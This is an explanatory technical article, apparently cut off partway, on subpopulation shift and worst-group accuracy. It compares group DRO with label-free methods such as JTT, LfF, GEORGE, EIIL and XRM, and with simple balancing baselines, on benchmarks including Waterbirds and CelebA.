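# The gap between label-free methods and group labels on subpopulation shift benchmarks

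## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the places where labels enter

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of different kinds of example between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it is later used on, while the kinds themselves stay the same. This matters because high overall accuracy can hide the fact that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes) is very inaccurate on some rare kind of example. The rare kind might be one group of patients in a hospital's X-ray archive, or harmless comments that mention a particular religion in the training data for an abuse filter.

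Some training methods correct much of this weakness. The most direct ones need someone to label every training example with its group, which is expensive. Other methods guess the groups or do without them. Several large comparative studies, most from 2021 to 2023, have tried to measure how much accuracy these methods lose. Their results depend a good deal on what counts as doing without the labels.

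### Waterbirds

The standard example is a set of doctored bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds such as gulls and mallards from landbirds. Waterbird and landbird are the classes. The background is an attribute, meaning a property of the example other than its class. A group is one combination of class and attribute, so Waterbirds has four. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which gives these counts:

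| Group | Training images | Share of the 4,795 | A classifier that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | always right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | always right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | always wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | always wrong |

Published group counts for the Waterbirds training set agree on the sizes but not on which group has which size. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) has a table listing 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, which would make about three quarters of the images waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe the group of 56 as waterbirds on land, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) puts waterbirds at 23% of the training images, which matches 1,113 out of 4,795. The table therefore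 swaps both the class names and the background names. This looks like a labelling mistake, and since the four sizes are right, it should not affect any accuracy that Idrissi and colleagues report.

Now take a classifier that ignores the bird and calls everything on a water background a waterbird. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95%, and wrong on all 240 of the others. Write $A_g$ for a model's accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ for the proportion of examples in that group. Then

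$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g .$$

The background classifier has $A_g = 1$ on the two large groups and $A_g = 0$ on the two small ones. Subpopulation shift changes the group proportions $p_g$. If each class were split evenly between land and water, average accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, and if the data held only the two small groups, it would fall to zero. Worst-group accuracy stays at zero throughout, and no mixture of these groups can push the average below it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Change is Hard* that the field aims to find the classifier that does best under the least favourable mixture of groups, which is equivalent to doing best on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound only for mixtures of the groups that have been defined, and only if the examples within each group have the same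 distribution in training and in use.

Real networks also do worse when the background doesn't match the bird, though the gap is smaller than for the background classifier. Liu and colleagues' network, trained in the ordinary way, had an accuracy of 99.3% for landbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water, but 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy was 97.3% when weighted by the training proportions, and would be 85.4% if the four groups counted equally. Models with the same average can still differ a lot on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network also averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, more than twelve points below that of Liu and colleagues' network.

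### Four more datasets and four kinds of shift

Four other datasets come up again and again in the comparisons.

- CelebA holds 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, where the class is blond or not blond hair and the attribute is the dataset's annotation of the person as male or female. Its smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 pictures, or 0.9% of the set.
- MultiNLI holds 206,175 training pairs of sentences, where the class records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that crowd workers tended to use when they wrote contradictions. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and still has one of those words.
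- CivilComments holds online comments, toxic or not, with mentions of eight identities (among them female, Muslim and Black) as attributes, which makes 16 groups that overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The smallest group has 1,003 comments in the version that Yang and colleagues use, and 12,731 when Idrissi and colleagues merge the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute.
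- MetaShift, in the version that Yang and colleagues use, holds 2,276 training photographs of cats and dogs, with cats more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. Its smallest group has 196 pictures, which at 8.6% makes it much the least lopsided of the five.

The rarest groups in Waterbirds and CelebA make up about the same percentage of their datasets, but the Waterbirds group has 56 images and the CelebA group has 1,387. A network can memorize 56 images without learning much about waterbirds in forests.

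The five datasets also differ in the kind of subpopulation shift they contain. Yang and colleagues distinguish four types, which they derive from a formula for the classifier's prediction. In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with a class in training but not afterwards. For example, a program that sorts household mail might train on a pile in which nearly every bill came in a window envelope, and then receive bills in plain ones. In attribute imbalance, some value of the attribute is rare whatever the class, as when a speech recognizer trains on thousands of adults and a handful of children. In class imbalance, a class itself is rare, such as cracked parts on a production line where almost every part is sound. In attribute generalization, some attribute values never occur in training, as when a road sign reader trained on summer pictures is used in snow.

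Real datasets mix these kinds of shift. Waterbirds is known for its spurious correlation between bird type and background, but it is also imbalanced, with 3,682 landbirds to 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds to 1,241 water ones. A method may therefore improve on Waterbirds by correcting the class imbalance without addressing the backgrounds.

### What ordinary training minimizes, and what group DRO minimizes

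Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network to make a loss small. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that is large when the network's prediction for input $x$ is far from the true class $y$. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

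The second form groups the terms of the same sum, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is their average loss. Each group is weighted in proportion to its size. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, so in the ERM objective a fall of just 0.016 in the average loss on landbirds on land offsets a rise of 1 in the average loss on waterbirds on land.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, drops the sizes and minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

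$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta) = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

Here $q$ is any set of non-negative group weights that add up to one. The two forms are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Computing $L_g$ requires a group label on every training example, which is what makes the method expensive. It needs no labels after training, since the network predicts from the image alone.

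Sagawa and colleagues turn the version with weights into an algorithm. At each step, it draws a group at random, draws an example from that group and computes the loss $\ell$. It multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. Then it adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight. A group with a persistently high loss thus gains weight until the network improves on it. For example, suppose four groups start with a weight of 25% each, the step size is 0.01, and the loss is 2 in one group and 0.1 in the others. If the losses stayed constant, 100 draws from each group would raise the high-loss group's weight to about 69%. Simple balancing methods also give small groups more weight, but they fix the weights in advance from the group sizes.

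A large network can fit every training example, which limits group DRO and also accounts for much of the trouble with label-free methods. Once every example's loss is close to zero, the average loss that ERM minimizes and the worst-group loss that group DRO minimizes are both close to zero, and the two objectives no longer conflict. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where both methods fitted the training pictures almost perfectly under standard settings and both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO began to help when they kept the network from fitting everything, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large parameters more heavily than usual, by a factor of 1,000 on CelebA and 10,000 on Waterbirds. With the heavier penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ERM, and on Waterbirds it was 84.6% and 21.3%. Also adding to each group's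 loss a term that shrinks as the group grows ($C/\sqrt{n_g}$, for a constant $C$ that the experimenter tunes) raised group DRO to 90.5% on Waterbirds.

Besides its objective, a method has a few settings, such as the penalty, the stopping point and $C$, that have to be chosen by comparing scores on data the network did not train on. If those scores are worst-group accuracies, choosing the settings also requires group labels.

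### Three label regimes

Group labels can be used in training or in model selection, which means choosing settings and a stopping point from validation scores. Yang and colleagues ran their comparison under all three arrangements that make practical sense.

In this setting, a method may use group labels from both the training and validation sets. Group DRO in its original form belongs here, and its results are usually the target for other methods.

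Some methods train on class labels alone and use a smaller validation set with group labels to choose hyperparameters. The method of Liu and colleagues does this, as do most methods that their developers describe as working without group information. This takes fewer group labels than labeling the training set, since the usual validation sets are two to ten times smaller (1,199 images for Waterbirds), but someone still has to know what the groups are.

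When neither the training set nor the validation set has group labels, methods that work on groups use classes instead, and model selection uses worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues call this the hardest and most realistic setting and report their main results under it. "GroupDRO" in their main table therefore means group DRO over classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, and it uses much less information than group DRO with full group labels.

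Methods that train without group labels may still use them in held-out data. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method in their main comparison, including plain ERM, needs a validation set with attribute labels. Liu and colleagues likewise tuned their ERM baseline on worst-group validation accuracy, so the 72.6% above already depends partly on group labels. Held-out data can also be used to fit part of the model. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) keep the features of a trained network and refit only its last layer on held-out data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds. Building such data ordinarily takes group labels, so a method of this type can learn its final classifier from labelled groups even when the training set is unlabelled.

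Finally, group information can enter through the construction of the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, and they point out that in ordinary practice a validation set would be as skewed as the training set. A classifier that uses only the background gets half of each class wrong on their balanced validation set, so class labels alone are enough to detect it. On a skewed set it would score 95% in both classes. Waterbirds results reported "without any group labels" therefore still benefit from the group information used to build the validation set. The official CelebA split does not provide this benefit.

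Group labels also don't have to be perfect to be useful. In a supplementary test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO without the male/female attribute. They instead supplied a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

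### The gap and the share of it that a method closes

Write $W$ for the worst-group accuracy of a method on the test set. The gap is what group labels are worth over ordinary training, and the share closed is the part of it that some other method recovers:

$$\text{gap} = W_{\text{oracle}} - W_{\text{ERM}}, \qquad \text{share closed} = \frac{W_{\text{method}} - W_{\text{ERM}}}{W_{\text{oracle}} - W_{\text{ERM}}}.$$

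Liu and colleagues call group DRO with full group labels the "oracle" because it has information that the other methods lack. Their method, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.6% for ERM, 86.7% for JTT and 91.4% for the oracle, so JTT closed 14.1 points, or 75%, of the 18.8-point gap between ERM and the oracle.

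Liu and colleagues also report an average of 75% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the figure later researchers tend to see first. It is the mean of four shares that range from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Averaging the accuracies first and then dividing gives 78%.

The share is convenient but fragile, partly because it depends on the ERM baseline. Liu and colleagues trained their own ERM models but took the oracle's results on three of the datasets from Sagawa and colleagues, whose tuned ERM model reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds. With that baseline, JTT's share would be 83% without any change in JTT's own accuracy. The oracle also need not be an upper bound. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so on CivilComments Liu and colleagues trained it on four merged groups and scored it on all 16. The 95% there therefore compares JTT with an oracle trained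 for a somewhat different target. When the oracle is only a point or two ahead of ERM, half a point of noise in one run can move the share by 25 percentage points or more, so it is safer to compare the accuracies directly.

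## How label-free methods work and what their authors reported

Label-free methods have to find the training examples that should get more weight without using group labels. Most of them use the high loss that an ordinary network has, early in training, on examples where the attribute points to the wrong class. Partway through training on Waterbirds, the network misclassifies most of the waterbirds on land, so a list of its mistakes can partly replace a list of that group's members. The list also includes other examples, because blurred images, mislabelled images and images from the rarer class can have a high loss too. The methods differ in how they make the list and how they use it.

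### Training on the highest losses: CVaR DRO

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. CVaR DRO trains a network to minimize the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples that currently have the highest loss:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha)=\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

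Because each weight $q_i$ is capped, the total weight must be spread over at least $\alpha n$ examples. The weighted sum of losses is largest when the weight is divided equally among the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses. In practice, the algorithm finds the highest-loss examples in each small batch, gives them more weight, updates the network and repeats.

The objective does not use group labels, but it bounds the average loss of any group with at least $\alpha n$ members. Giving each of the group's $n_g$ members a weight of $1/n_g$ stays under the cap, so the group's average loss cannot exceed $J_{\text{CVaR}}$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, a low CVaR loss therefore guarantees a low loss in every group, whatever the groups are. The method assumes that this bound is tight enough to be useful, which requires the highest losses to fall mostly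 in the neglected groups.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced algorithms that optimize the objective using a number of gradient evaluations that does not grow with the training set. In tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs), the algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that process the whole dataset at every step. The proofs cover only convex losses, which excludes deep networks.

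Liu and colleagues found that CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by only 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 0.1 on MultiNLI. On CelebA it gained 17.2 points, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. They then tracked which examples the method weighted up. The best $\alpha$ for CelebA was 0.00852, which selects 1,387 of the 162,770 pictures, exactly the number of blond men. The bound therefore applied, yet the selection included only 13% of the blond men. On Waterbirds the best $\alpha$ was 0.2, which selects 959 images. Even if these had included all 56 waterbirds on land, that group would have received less than 6% of the weight, and at some points in training only about 20% of the group was included. The selection also keeps changing, because examples drop out as soon as the network improves on them.

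### Two networks side by side: Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reported that a correlation in the training data harmed a network only when the correlated attribute was easier to learn than the class. One experiment used handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to name the digit was right on 50.3% of a test set in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network with unbiased training data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the equally strong correlation with the digit did no harm. When the attribute was easier to learn, the loss on images that fit the correlation fell quickly to zero, while the loss on the others rose at first and came down later.

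Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time on the same batches. The biased network is there to learn the easy rule as thoroughly as possible. Its loss is the generalized cross-entropy $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient of this loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so examples that the network already classifies well count most. With $q=0.7$, the value that Nam and colleagues used, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient and one with $p=0.1$ keeps 20%. The debiased network, which is the one to keep, trains with ordinary cross-entropy and weights each example by

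$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x)+\ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the losses of the biased and the debiased network. Where the biased network's loss is near zero and the other's is not, the weight is near zero. Where only the biased network has a high loss, the weight is near one.

The method assumes that the attribute is easier to learn than the class and that some training examples break the correlation. It also needs the amplification. When the biased network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on digits in an unexpected colour was 44.4%, compared with 44.8% for plain training and 74.2% for the full method.

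On CelebA hair colour, Nam and colleagues report average accuracies of 52.5% for plain training, 81.2% for LfF and 83.4% for group DRO on the pictures that go against the correlation, meaning blond men and women who are not blond. By this measure, LfF closed 93% of the gap between plain training and group DRO. Worst-group accuracy cannot be higher than such an average and may be far lower. Nam and colleagues took $q$ from earlier work, describe no tuning on group-labelled data, and used CelebA's official validation split as their test set.

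Liu and colleagues measured LfF's worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 77.2% after tuning it on a validation set with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 24.4%, well below ERM's. Nam and colleagues' fixed settings evidently suited CelebA better than those chosen by average accuracy, but LfF provides no way to tell which settings will suit a new dataset.

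### A fixed list of mistakes: Just Train Twice

JTT simplifies LfF by separating the two networks in time. In the first stage an identification model trains with ERM for $T$ epochs (passes through the training data), with $T$ small enough that it does not fit everything. The training examples that it misclassifies form the error set $E$. In the second stage a new network, the final model, trains from the start with every example in $E$ counted $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

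$$J(\theta)=\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The assumption is that a network of limited capacity fits the examples that follow the correlation and fails on those that break it. If the identification model trains for too many epochs $T$, it memorizes the training set and the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high only for $T$ between about 40 and 60 epochs.

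Liu and colleagues afterwards used the group labels to examine the error set. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set. Together with their figures for the other groups, this gives an error set of roughly 256 images, with the composition shown below. The last column gives each group's share of an epoch for a hypothetical upweighting factor of 50.

| Group | Training images | In the error set (about) | Share of an epoch, before | Share with factor 50 |
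|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 21% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 135 | 22% | 44% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 14% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the class imbalance. Removing these images from the error set cut worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every image in the full error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. So JTT works mainly by changing the proportions of the groups, and part of its gain on Waterbirds comes from giving all waterbirds more weight.

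When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set from the final model's mistakes every 10 or 20 epochs instead of keeping it fixed, which makes JTT behave more like CVaR DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. Updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly higher than standard JTT.

"Just Train Twice" compared JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO on four datasets and tuned each on worst-group validation accuracy. The percentages in brackets are the shares of the gap closed.

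| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 (18%) | 64.4 (41%) | 68.0 (1%) | 60.5 (25%) |
| LfF | 78.0 (29%) | 77.2 (72%) | 70.2 (23%) | 58.8 (11%) |
| JTT | 86.7 (75%) | 81.1 (81%) | 72.6 (48%) | 69.3 (95%) |
| Group DRO with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

JTT's shares average 75%, as its developers claim, against 34% for LfF and 21% for CVaR DRO. JTT's largest share is on CivilComments, where Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes does about as well as group DRO, so a high share there is weak evidence that JTT found the groups. The 75% average also depends on having group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on average validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below the ERM results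 in the table. That comparison is somewhat unfair to JTT because ERM was tuned on worst-group accuracy, but 62.5% is also little better than the 60.0% of Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network.

A small set of validation labels can be enough for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), it kept a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. With a twentieth, accuracy fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough to maintain worst-group accuracy.

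### Clusters as groups: GEORGE

Another family of methods guesses a group for every example and then runs group DRO on the guesses. GEORGE, introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), guesses the groups by clustering. It first trains an ordinary network on the class labels. It then takes each example's features, the numbers in the layer just before the classifier, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and splits each class into clusters of examples with similar features. It chooses the number of clusters using a score for how well they separate, then searches for small clusters that the main pass missed, since rare groups tend to be small. Finally, it trains a new network with group DRO on the clusters. GEORGE assigns the validation examples to the same clusters and picks the stopping point with the best worst-cluster accuracy, so model selection needs no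 group labels either.

The assumption is that groups within a class occupy different regions of feature space. This should hold whenever a network is more accurate on one group than another, because its prediction depends only on the features. If two groups of the same class had identical feature distributions, the network would be equally accurate on both. A larger gap in accuracy means that the distributions are easier to separate. Sohoni and colleagues also prove that if each group is a distinct Gaussian cloud in a known feature space, training on the estimated groups (with probabilities in place of hard assignments) approaches the best possible worst-group loss at the same rate as training on the true ones, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Real feature spaces are messier. On Waterbirds, one cluster always held at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds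 made up as little as 19% of that cluster.

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 40.3% for ERM, 53.7% for GEORGE and 89.3% for group DRO with the true groups, so GEORGE closed 27% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 63.3% to 76.2%. Across the four datasets tested, GEORGE cut worst-group error by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO. Those averages imply that group DRO reached about 90.6% on Waterbirds, in which case GEORGE would have closed about 47% of the gap there.

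In the abstract of the April 2022 version, Sohoni and colleagues claim gains of up to 22 points, compared with 12.9 and 13.4 points in the main comparison. The larger gain is on Waterbirds with a different validation set. By default, they reweighted the validation examples to match the skewed proportions of the training set. When they instead kept the balanced validation set that Sagawa and colleagues built, GEORGE reached 83.3% and ERM 60.7%, a gain of 22.6 points that is partly due to the group information used to build that set.

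Better features helped much more on one dataset, CelebA. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the outputs of BiT, a large image network pretrained by others on many more pictures, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy there rose to 87.3%, closing 96% of the gap. At least 93% of the cluster that best matched blond men was blond men, compared with as little as 14% before. On the other datasets, BiT features gave worse results than those from GEORGE's own network. Someone without group labels would not know in advance which features to use, and Sohoni and colleagues leave automating the choice to future work.

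Clustering can also find groups that nobody thought to label. In a skin lesion dataset, about half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign images without a patch into two sets, one containing mostly lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose. Retraining on the clusters didn't improve accuracy there, but a user would have learned where the classifier was weak.

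### Environments that contradict a reference model: EIIL

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) presents EIIL, which divides the training data into two inferred groups, called environments, so that the same score from a reference model goes with different labels in each. Suppose the reference model uses only the background and gives every bird on water the same high "waterbird" score. The difference between environments is largest when one contains the birds that match their backgrounds and the other contains the mismatched birds. A high score then always goes with a waterbird in the first environment and a landbird in the second, so a classifier that has to work in both cannot use the background.

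The algorithm starts from a reference model $\Phi$, usually an ERM network, and holds it fixed. Each example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the algorithm adjusts these probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_{e}\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,\tilde R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi,q)\Big|_{w=1}\Big\|,\qquad \tilde R^{e}(\Phi,q)=\frac1N\sum_{i}q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i).$$

Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies the reference model's outputs. If rescaling the outputs would greatly lower the loss within an environment, the gradient there is large and the model's scores fit that environment badly. A new network then trains on the two environments, with group DRO or with a method that penalizes features whose relation to the class changes between environments. For large datasets, Creager and colleagues replaced the gradient search by putting the reference model's errors in one environment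 and its correct answers in the other. They note that the first stage of JTT makes the same split.

EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues used a network after a single epoch, because longer training gave worse results. In a test with coloured digits, they varied the share of wrong class labels, which changed how well a digit's shape predicted its label. With over 20% wrong labels, ERM learned colour, and EIIL did better than a method with hand-made environments. With under 10%, ERM learned shape, and splitting the data by ERM's mistakes did not give EIIL useful environments.

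On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% for ERM, 78.7% for EIIL and 84.6% for group DRO, so EIIL closed 76% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Creager and colleagues did not tune on group labels here, but they reused settings that Sagawa and colleagues had chosen using group labels. The group DRO result is also a weak oracle, and EIIL would close 61% of the gap if the oracle were Sagawa and colleagues' best result, 90.5%.

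On CivilComments, with tuning on worst-group validation accuracy, the three accuracies were 61.6%, 67.0% and 69.8%, a share of 66%. The tuning selected a constant classifier as the reference model. It gives every comment the same class, so its errors are all the comments of the other class. EIIL's two environments were therefore the toxic and the non-toxic comments, and the method amounted to group DRO over classes, so its gain did not come from inferring groups.

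### Mistakes on held-out data: XRM

JTT and EIIL both have to stop a network at the right moment, since a network that has fitted its training set makes no mistakes to learn from. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) proposes cross-risk minimization (XRM), which avoids this problem by testing each network on data it has not seen. Two twin classifiers each train on a random half of the training set. When one twin makes a confident mistake on an example from the other half, the other twin learns to imitate the mistake. For example, if one twin confidently classifies a photograph of a duck in a forest as a landbird, the other twin then trains on that photograph as a landbird. Both twins come to rely more and more on the background. XRM chooses its hyperparameters using the number of imitated mistakes. After training, it uses a formula based on the twins' mistakes to assign an environment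 to every training and validation example, and any method that needs group labels can use these environments instead. XRM takes about as long as one ERM run.

Like LfF, XRM assumes that the spurious attribute is the easiest thing for a network to learn, and it uses no human group labels at any stage. *Discovering environments with XRM* claims that methods trained on the environments XRM discovers reach "oracle performance". The JTT, GEORGE and EIIL papers make no claim this strong for these benchmarks in general.

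### What would count as matching the oracle

A label-free method would convincingly match group DRO if its worst-group accuracy were within run-to-run noise of group DRO's on several datasets, with the same network and tuning budget for both. The label-free method would have no group labels in its validation set, and the comparison would use the best version of group DRO. Class balancing alone should fall well short of the oracle on at least some of the datasets, since otherwise a match is no evidence that the method found the groups.

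XRM's claim is of this kind, and it covers the hardest setting because XRM also labels the validation set. The other methods' results meet some of the conditions. JTT came within 0.6 points of group DRO on CivilComments, but class balancing does as well there, and the oracle trained on merged groups. GEORGE with BiT features came within 2.0 points on CelebA without any validation labels, and the reported error ranges (87.3 ± 1.3 and 89.3 ± 0.9) just overlap, but the same features did worse than the default elsewhere. LfF beat group DRO on coloured digits. When 99.5% of the training images followed the correlation, LfF scored 63.5% on the images that broke it, against 57.1% for group DRO and 28.2% for plain training. That score is an average over many groups, whereas group DRO optimizes the worst one.

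### Why the numbers do not make a ranking

The next table lists the results for LfF, GEORGE and EIIL from the papers that introduced them. All figures are worst-group accuracies except those in the LfF row.

| Method and dataset | ERM | Method | Group DRO | Share closed | Group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF, CelebA (average of two groups) | 52.5 | 81.2 | 83.4 | 93% | none described |
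| GEORGE, Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | about 90.6 | about 47% | no |
| GEORGE, CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 27% | no |
| GEORGE with BiT, CelebA | 40.3 | 87.3 | 89.3 | 96% | no |
| EIIL, Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 76% | indirectly, through reused settings |
| EIIL, CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 66% | yes |

If these rows were sorted together with JTT's, the order would depend on the baselines. On Waterbirds, JTT and EIIL close almost the same share of their gaps, 75% and 76%, but JTT's final worst-group accuracy is 8 points higher. The ERM baseline is 60.3% in Creager and colleagues' experiments and 72.6% in Liu and colleagues'. Measured against Liu and colleagues' baseline and oracle, EIIL's share on Waterbirds would drop from 76% to 32%, and GEORGE's from about 47% to 19%.

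Comparing raw accuracies doesn't solve the problem, because they depend just as much on tuning. Changing only the validation score used to select settings raised LfF's accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.1% to 78.0%, a difference larger than the gap between ERM and the oracle. GEORGE gained 7 points from a more balanced validation set. The amount of tuning also varied. Creager and colleagues mostly used settings that others had found, while Liu and colleagues searched over the settings of every method they ran, except for the oracle on three datasets. Network size differed too. Nam and colleagues used an 18-layer image network on CelebA, and Creager and colleagues used a 50-layer one on Waterbirds.

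Liu and colleagues' comparison is the closest to a fair one, since a single team tuned JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO in the same way. But that team had designed JTT and knew its settings best. Idrissi and colleagues later reran JTT alongside plain balancing and gave every method the same tuning budget.

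## Simple balancing against group DRO on four datasets

Part of JTT's gain on Waterbirds came from giving all waterbirds more weight, including those on water. If correcting the class sizes already helps, balancing alone might come close to JTT, or even to group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues tested this in a study released in 2021 and published in conference proceedings in 2022, comparing four simple balancing methods with ERM, JTT and group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

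### Four ways to balance

An experimenter can balance a dataset across classes or groups, either by discarding common examples or by showing the network rare ones more often. This gives four baselines, SUBY, SUBG, RWY and RWG, where SUB stands for subsampling, RW for reweighting, Y for the class label and G for the group.

- SUBY keeps the whole of the smallest class and a random subset of the same size from every other class. The draw happens once, before training.
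- SUBG does the same with groups, so every group shrinks to the size of the smallest.
- RWY keeps all the data but changes the odds of drawing each example, so that each batch has equal numbers from every class on average.
- RWG does the same with groups.

SUBY and RWY need only class labels. SUBG and RWG need a group label on every training example, as group DRO does.

Subsampling by group leaves very little data. The counts that Idrissi and colleagues list, with the eight identities in CivilComments merged into one attribute, imply these sizes:

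| Dataset | Full training set | SUBY keeps | SUBG keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,226 | 224 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 | 5,548 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 205,866 | 9,126 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 61,030 | 50,924 |

Reweighting instead has the side effect of repeating examples. RWG draws a quarter of its samples from each of the four CelebA groups, so in one epoch it draws each image of a blond man about 29 times and each image of a non-blond person about 0.6 times on average.

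Balancing the classes also moves the groups closer to balance, because every group lies inside a class, but how far depends on the dataset. In CivilComments the four groups make up 55%, 34%, 7% and 5% of the training data, and class balancing changes these shares to 31%, 19%, 29% and 21%. In CelebA it raises the share of blond men only from 0.9% to 2.9%. In MultiNLI the classes are already almost equal, so nothing changes. Class balancing should therefore help most on CivilComments and not at all on MultiNLI.

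### The same tuning budget for every method

For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (the penalty on large parameters), batch size and any settings specific to the method. They ran each combination five times, with different shuffling, subsampling and starting values for the last layer, for a total of 7,000 runs. The image classifiers were 50-layer networks (ResNet-50) pretrained on ImageNet, and the text classifiers were based on BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Training lasted up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets.

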